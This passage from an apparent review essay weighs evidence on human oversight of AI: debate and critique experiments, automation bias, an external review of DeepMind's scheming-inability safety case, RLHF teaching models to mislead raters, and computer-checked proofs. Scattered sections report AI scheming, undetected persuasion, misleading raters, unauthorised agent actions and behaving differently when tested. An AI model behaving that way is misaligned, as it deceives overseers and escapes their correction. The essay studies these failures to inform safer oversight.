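*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 non-expert human judges. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. The judges chose between two statements before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. The model had no special documents, so its advantage was general knowledge and skill. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false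 belief about the topic.

| Experiment | Help the judges received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser did not. The COVID-19 experiment shows the danger of a single adviser most clearly. In 140 sessions, an adviser argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and the judge gave up the right answer in about half of them.

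But after a debate, the judges still got 30% of the COVID-19 claims wrong. In the newer experiment, judges in the debate group were right 57.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the percentages imply that the group had only about 92 judges, so their score is not clearly better than guessing. That result is good evidence that debate can correct some false beliefs, but weak evidence that it makes a non-expert a reliable judge.

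Combining several judges helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and gave more weight to the confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Individual judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of judges. A company could act on the confident verdicts and investigate the rest, though one in four of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

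AI companies may prefer AI judges, which are cheaper and faster. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 answered about 85% of the same questions correctly before debate, which suggests a large knowledge gap for the human judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

It is less clear whether debate works when the debaters are much stronger than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research that tested oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the system under oversight became stronger. The experiments with human judges also used questions whose answers experts already knew, because the researchers needed those answers to mark the judges' decisions. These experiments therefore test whether debate helps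 people who know less than an expert, and leave open whether it would help an expert who knows less than the AI.

### Criticism and evidence as help

An AI system can also help by criticising an answer, leaving the person to judge whether the criticism is right. If that is still too difficult, another AI system can criticise the criticism. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 graduates on difficult multiple-choice questions from Chinese school mathematics exams. On their own, the graduates answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.3% for Qwen2.5-72B, an AI model that newer ones have since overtaken.

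When the graduates saw two of the model's solutions before answering, their accuracy rose to 68.8%. Adding two AI criticisms of those solutions raised it only to 70.3%, or about one more right answer in 64, and a further round of criticism lowered it to 65.6%. The graduates benefited from seeing worked solutions, but the small changes after adding criticism could largely be due to chance. Judging the two solutions also took slightly longer than answering unaided, about 25 minutes per question instead of 23.

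The strongest result comes from fact-checking, a more ordinary task. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time and the AI checker 87.7%. On the 280 sentences where the AI checker was least confident, however, a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI checker 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI checker for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

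Accuracy reached 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations that the AI checker had found, but not its verdict. Showing them the checker's explanation, confidence and verdict made them rely on it too much. These results support giving reviewers evidence rather than conclusions. As people improved with practice, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful.

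This method also leaves many errors in sentences that no person checks. By these figures, the AI checker was confident but wrong on about 125 sentences, which account for three-quarters of the errors that remained at 91.3% accuracy. More careful work by the human checkers could not have caught them.

### An outside review of a safety case

For a large decision such as releasing a model, the reviewer may have to judge a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a model could cause such harm only if it could both hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can and understand its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested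 that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do both.

The need for such skill in hiding depends on human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI model under similar supervision would need comparable skill. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) objected in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the safety case doesn't specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut it down. They also thought the comparison with employees was weak, because AI can act faster and produce more than people can realistically check. Reviewers also get tired, come under time pressure and trust machines too readily. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

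The reviewers gave examples of severe harm that required no concealment. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. Both accidents show that ordinary checks can let through a disastrous change that nobody tried to hide, though they don't show that a deliberate saboteur would succeed.

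The objections show only that DeepMind had not proved its oversight was strong. The reviewers had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on release or written it only as research. DeepMind had itself listed several of the same weaknesses.

This example of outside review is fairly encouraging. Six people working about one day a week for three months found gaps in a central assumption. The same work would take six full-time reviewers about three weeks, well within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests. But this was only one round of review, and the six people spent some of their time reconstructing information that DeepMind had not published.

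No one appears to have measured how often such a review would stop an unsafe release. Researchers could plant flaws in safety cases and count how many the reviewers find, though reviewers who find those flaws might still miss a danger in the model.

### Whether overseers lose their skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that extended use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer." They start from the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, the operator gets less practice and loses track of what the machine is doing, but still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong.

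Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If tired people approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, and developers treat those approvals as signs of success, models may learn to write such plans. The proposed remedies include regular work without AI, rotating reviewers between tasks, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

The claim about lost skill is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for fatigue. Much of it concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervise agents for months. In the month-long news experiment described earlier, people became less accurate without the chatbot. Law students in the Minnesota trial who had used AI did no worse on closed-book questions, but that trial covered one short exercise. The fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers happened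 within a session, so a break might reverse it.

One of three opposing views that Mitchell and colleagues consider is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. Their reply may be right, but only long-term measurements of real overseers could settle the question.

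Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs are necessary but will not solve the problem, because explanations can increase misplaced trust and no interface can prevent fatigue in a long session. Microsoft's third study supports the point about trust. Its improved interface made people more confident when they missed an error, without helping them catch more errors.

The last objection is that vigilant oversight will become unnecessary as developers learn to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that developers have not yet learned to do this, and that one of the main methods for doing it trains models on human ratings. This is a strong reply to anyone relying on such ratings, because careless raters would weaken the training as well as the oversight. It is weaker against methods that don't depend on human approval.

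Handing routine approvals to software, as Anthropic has done, reduces users' fatigue but also takes away their practice at judging commands. If Claude Code's auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user must then start judging commands when something may already be going wrong, in work they may not have been following.

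## Where professional review resembles oversight of advanced AI and where it does not

The radiologists, doctors and lawyers in the studies above were not overseeing advanced AI. Their results bear on plans for it only through an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Trained professionals who are answerable for their work miss many AI errors.
2. People who oversee more capable AI will face harder conditions.
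3. Human approval will therefore protect people even less from more capable AI.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is too broad. Harder review conditions lower the catch rate, but a more capable AI may make fewer errors. In the earlier example, the better tool cut escaped errors from 60 to 18 per 1,000, although its reviewer caught a much smaller share of errors. Total harm falls unless each escaped error does more than 3.3 times as much damage as before. The argument is therefore most worrying where a single error could be disastrous.

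### Would more time or money have helped the professionals?

Professionals caught few errors in some studies and most of them in others. Radiologists in Dratsch's study caught about 27% of wrong suggestions, and primary care doctors corrected 25–35% of planted errors. But radiologists who only had to proofread found 80–89% of errors, and law students with up to ten minutes per case caught most of their assistant's mistakes. Perhaps the professionals who caught few errors could have caught more but lacked the time or a reason to try.

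Time pressure can greatly impair professional judgment. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of clinical questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one, though they were not checking AI output. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* cites a study of judges who were supposed to read each case file and compare their own conclusion with an AI's. Under heavy time pressure, they often followed the AI without reading the file separately.

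*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes automation bias as most dangerous when the reviewer is short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. Giving the reviewer more time removes only the first of these conditions.

Experiments with financial incentives have had mixed results. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake relied less on AI advice and gave more correct answers, but they admitted ignorance far less often than people who had no AI advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested incentives on 180 people. A dynamic scheme reduced overreliance on the AI, while a static one led people to pursue the reward at the expense of good decisions. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people deliberated longer when the stakes were higher, yet tended to accept more of the AI's wrong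 recommendations.

Time and incentives therefore probably explain part of the professionals' poor results and nearly all of what happened at Cigna, but incentives can't explain Dratsch's results. There is good evidence that professionals miss many AI errors under ordinary working conditions, but much weaker evidence that a well-rested expert with a week to do the review would miss as many.

This rival explanation is reassuring about advanced AI only if the people overseeing it will have more time and better incentives than insurers' doctors do. A company deciding whether to release its own model has money at stake, as insurers do.

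### When the AI knows more than its reviewer

The radiologists could have read the films without help, but a person who approves the work of a more capable system may be unable to do that work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate. It also describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice made their diagnoses significantly less accurate than when they worked unaided.

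Something similar already happens with software. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Experts also relied too much on AI in areas slightly outside their expertise, such as an unfamiliar programming language.

A reviewer who can't judge the substance may judge the quality of the argument instead. Relins and Birks cite experiments with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. They conclude that reliability may fall as persuasiveness rises. That is too strong as a general claim, because the experiments tested the effect of deliberately making models more persuasive, not whether well-argued answers are usually worse. Sánchez considers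 it plausible that fluent prose increases automation bias but found no study that tested this directly.

A reviewer's ignorance matters less when the reviewer can check the result without understanding how the system reached it. An engineer can measure whether a new battery lasts longer without understanding the chemistry that an AI used to design it. But that measurement won't reveal that the battery catches fire after three years, so someone still has to know which tests to run.

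### Training AI to win human approval

Developers train language models partly on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. If the raters overlook an error, training can reward it. X-ray software usually learns from images with labelled findings, so its training does not favor output that a radiologist would approve of. Chatbots that draft legal briefs and replies to patients learn partly from ratings, so some of the evidence from professional review may already include this effect.

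Selecting for approval makes work look better than it is, even when nothing is trying to deceive anyone. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove this in a simple model. Each possible answer has a true quality and an apparent quality, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and ρ is the correlation between them. If a judge picks the best-looking of N answers, then on average:

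True quality of the chosen answer = ρ × its apparent quality

The chosen answer is partly good and partly lucky in how it looks. For a judge with ρ = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | Apparent quality of the chosen one | True quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

True quality still improves in this model, but the judge increasingly overestimates it. Results can be worse in practice. When Reddy M and Karmakar used a crude automatic judge to choose among short computer programs, true quality peaked at about 512 candidates and then fell. With 2,048 candidates, it was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.83 when they chose by running the programs. In a larger test, quality levelled off instead of falling. In separate tests with AI judges, a stronger judge held up significantly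 better than a weak one. None of these experiments used human judges.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did. They trained small models to answer questions about a long passage or to write programs, using automatic stand-ins for human approval. People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Training hardly improved accuracy, but people rejected fewer of the wrong answers:

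| Task | Wrong answers rejected before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with rewards based on judgements of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, with rewards based on general chatbot ratings | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The judges earned more when they were right, and those checking programs spent slightly longer on programs written after the model was trained (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the fall in their accuracy. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that the judges wrote. Lack of time may explain why the judges missed so many errors even before training. They had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read.

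This experiment is in serious dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report that the model giving the rewards was not given the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. The training software also cut the passages so short that the language model usually lacked the information it needed to answer. When they fixed both problems, used a newer model and had it reason step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human judges.

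The original researchers reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that hiding the passage imitates real supervision, because busy people can't read a long source for every answer. They add that popular training software often cuts texts short. The first point reasonably defends using a poorly informed judge, but it doesn't justify withholding the passage from the model that has to answer, which can then only bluff, like a lawyer's assistant who has never seen the file.

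The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. It may be more relevant where the judge can't check the answer, but even that result is fragile. When Fluri's team kept the newer model but again hid the passage from the model giving the rewards and shortened it for the model answering, accuracy stayed close to chance instead of falling.

Other evidence supports the more modest claim that approval and accuracy can diverge. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested AI models that stand in for human raters, using pairs of answers that differed in features such as length and jargon. The models' preferences conflicted with those of most people in 39.4% of comparisons. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes a study by Cheng and colleagues in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants still trusted the validating assistants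 more and preferred them. Fluri's team also accepts that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

### Shared errors, irreversible actions and missing feedback

Unlike two radiologists, a thousand copies of one model have the same weaknesses. Suppose a thousand people each make 100 decisions, and each decision has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. About 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions will be wrong. Now suppose one model makes all the decisions, with a 1% chance of a flaw that makes every decision wrong and no errors otherwise. Although the expected number of errors is still 1,000, the model is more dangerous for an organisation that could survive 1,000 errors but not 100,000.

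Repetition also makes a shared flaw easier to discover. If a reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing it in each review, the chance that someone notices it in 100 independent reviews is over 99% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The developer can then correct every copy. This works only if the reviewer who notices the flaw reports it, reviewers don't all have the same blind spot, and the first hundred errors do no irreparable harm.

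Irreversible harm can get past human review in medicine as well as with AI agents, since a missed cancer may spread before anyone finds it. AI agents differ mainly in how quickly they can act. Mitchell and colleagues cite agents that deleted files, made private data public or moved money without authorisation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks for approval only after taking an irreversible step, its request is "notification rather than control".

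Developers can prevent some of these harms by limiting what an agent can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a sandbox that stops an AI system from posting online or editing a computer's files. A sandbox doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention, but it also prevents useful work that requires the blocked actions.

Mistakes in professional review sometimes come to light later, as when a new scan reveals a cancer that a radiologist missed or a patient appeals against a denial. If someone approves AI-written code with a hidden security hole, there may be no appeal and no visible sign of the mistake until an attacker exploits it. This difference is only partial, because problems in professional work often go unreported too. In the Dutch hospitals, complaints, legal claims and incident reports covered only 18 of 498 adverse events. Some AI work also gives much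 faster feedback than medicine does, because a faulty program can crash within seconds.

Feedback helps a judge stay accurate. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments, training against a fixed automatic judge cut the model's real success by 90%. When they kept updating the judge with true results for a tenth of the work, success was six times as high. Lack of feedback is therefore a serious disadvantage for people watching for rare or hidden failures, and a smaller one for people overseeing everyday work.

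### Fewer decisions, with more time for each

An organisation can spend far longer checking a decision that could do great harm. In Lijo's search model, if a missed error becomes 1,000 times as harmful, the best checking time increases by about 35 minutes when an error takes five minutes on average to find, and by about 35 hours when it takes five hours. In either case, the extra time cuts the number of missed errors by a factor of 1,000. An organisation could easily spend another 35 hours on checks before releasing a new AI model, but not on each of the hundreds of commands that a coding agent runs in a day. The search model also assumes that the reviewer would eventually recognise the error, which may not be true if the AI system knows more than the reviewer.

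For everyday actions, an AI agent can ask for human approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Microsoft's view that people should review only high-impact or uncertain actions. It also describes OpenAI's design for Operator, a web-browsing agent that needed confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

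Suppose an agent makes 400 requests in an eight-hour day. A reviewer who sees all of them has 1.2 minutes for each. If software sends the reviewer only 20, that rises to 24 minutes. But the reviewer can't catch dangerous actions that the software doesn't send. If the software recognises 89% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's auto mode did in the test with paid testers, even a perfect reviewer can't catch more than 89%. That would still be far more than the 13.6% that the testers caught when they judged every request themselves.

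Choosing which decisions matter is difficult. In an example from Relins and Birks, an AI summary of a police incident seems like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether someone at risk needs protection. Attackers may also target this choice. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

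More time also can't make up for missing information. A radiologist has the whole image, but the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case lacked details they needed, even though they had three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains that they had to write their own definition of severe harm because DeepMind had not given one. They could not tell whether the case covered the language model alone or also the tools and memory that might be attached to it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

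### Testing the model instead of checking its work

Developers can run a model thousands of times on cases with known answers, without tiring it or letting it remember earlier attempts. No hospital could test a doctor so thoroughly. As calculated earlier, about 3,000 tests without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. If the test cases resemble real ones, the organisation then has evidence of how likely each new piece of work is to contain an error before anyone reviews it.

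Testing is less useful for the worst failures. Showing that a disaster happens in fewer than one in a million uses would take about three million tests with no disaster, and each test would have to be realistic enough for the disaster to occur. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so good results don't guarantee good behaviour in use.

Many tasks also lack known answers. Relins and Birks argue that there is no agreed standard for judging an AI-written intelligence analysis, because every fact in it can be correct while the analysis as a whole is misleading. Even where automatic tests exist, passing them may not be enough. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which AI-written programs often passed their tests but were still unfit for use.

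Test results can also become outdated. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case pointed out that it relies on the model lacking certain abilities, such as understanding its own situation, and that these abilities make AI products more useful. Developers are therefore likely to build models for which the old results no longer hold, whereas radiologists change much more slowly.

### What people checked in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

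Mathematics shows how far checking can go without a person reading the work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published only a four-page note and the proof itself, without a conventional paper. The proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step.

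The proof has 17 million lines. At one line per second, reading it would take about 4,700 hours. One of the independent checking programs got through it in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the day after its release, on four grounds:

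- Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages, had accepted every step.

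Human judgement was essential mainly for the first of these. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim and the rest only support it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version of the statement 16 months earlier, so no one could have adjusted the statement to suit this proof.

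Proof checkers can contain bugs. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has seen no AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, and Breitner wrote one of them. Sutherland used Claude Code to run his checks, so AI helped check AI output, but the proof checkers determined whether each step was valid.

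Computer checking has also kept up with the speed of AI. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that people spent about 20 work-years writing the 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026 an AI system wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. At the earlier pace, people would have needed about 520 work-years.

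The computer can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A programmer might write the theorem for "natural numbers", but in Lean these include zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement. Since it can't be proved, the mistake would be discovered when someone tried to prove it.

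A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous than a false one, because its proof will pass. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to cover the main result would be wrong about roughly 13% of the papers with Lean code.

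Checking the statement can also take a lot of work. A recent formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The formal classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most difficult of these definitions.

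### Why most professional work has no such checker

A mathematical proof contains everything needed to establish that it is right, but an X-ray report doesn't, because whether a shadow is cancer depends on the patient's body. Whether a legal brief is right depends on what earlier courts meant and what a judge will accept, and competent lawyers disagree about both. Reddy M and Karmakar note that nobody has worked out how to translate claims about the world, such as that a new drug is promising, into a form that a computer can prove.

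Software can still do parts of this work, such as confirming that a cited case exists, that a dose is below a set limit, or that a program never writes outside a certain folder. The reviewer then doesn't have to look for those errors, but still has to decide whether the case supports the argument, whether the dose suits the patient, and whether the program was restricted to the right folder.

The same limit applies to advanced AI. An engineer can write a precise rule that a computer can enforce for which files an agent may open, but not for "Do nothing that the user would regret." If developers replace that instruction with a list of forbidden actions, an agent can obey the list and still do harm that nobody thought to include. Finding what is missing from the list is the same kind of task as finding a missing precedent.

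### Which conclusions carry over

The argument from professional review is strongest for plans in which a person approves many small actions. Like the doctor answering messages, the user of a coding agent sees mostly sound work and has little time for each item. Anthropic's testers did even worse than the doctors, although the dangerous commands were supposed to be obvious. More capable agents may cause fewer problems, but there is little reason to expect people to catch a larger share of them unless software greatly reduces the number of approval requests.

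Evidence from professional review suggests that people who rate AI work for use in training will miss errors, especially omissions and errors in work they could not have done themselves. It provides no direct evidence that training makes those errors harder to catch. Support for that claim comes from the mathematics of selection, signs that people like flattering answers, and one disputed experiment. The claim is plausible enough to justify checking a sample of the ratings against the truth.

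The catch rates from radiology and medicine are a poor guide to how well people review an occasional decision to release a model, because several experts may have months for it and can test the model as well as read about it. Two lessons still apply. Reviewers can't find problems in evidence they never receive, whether it is a patient's file or a description of how a company will use its model. Reviewers also have a reason not to look closely if their employer loses money each time they refuse approval.

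The pessimistic conclusion mostly does not hold for work that a computer can fully verify. If a reliable program has checked all 17 million lines, nobody needs to catch errors in them. People still have to confirm that the statement at the top is the one they wanted, and they can do that well if they understand the subject and the statement is short enough to read.
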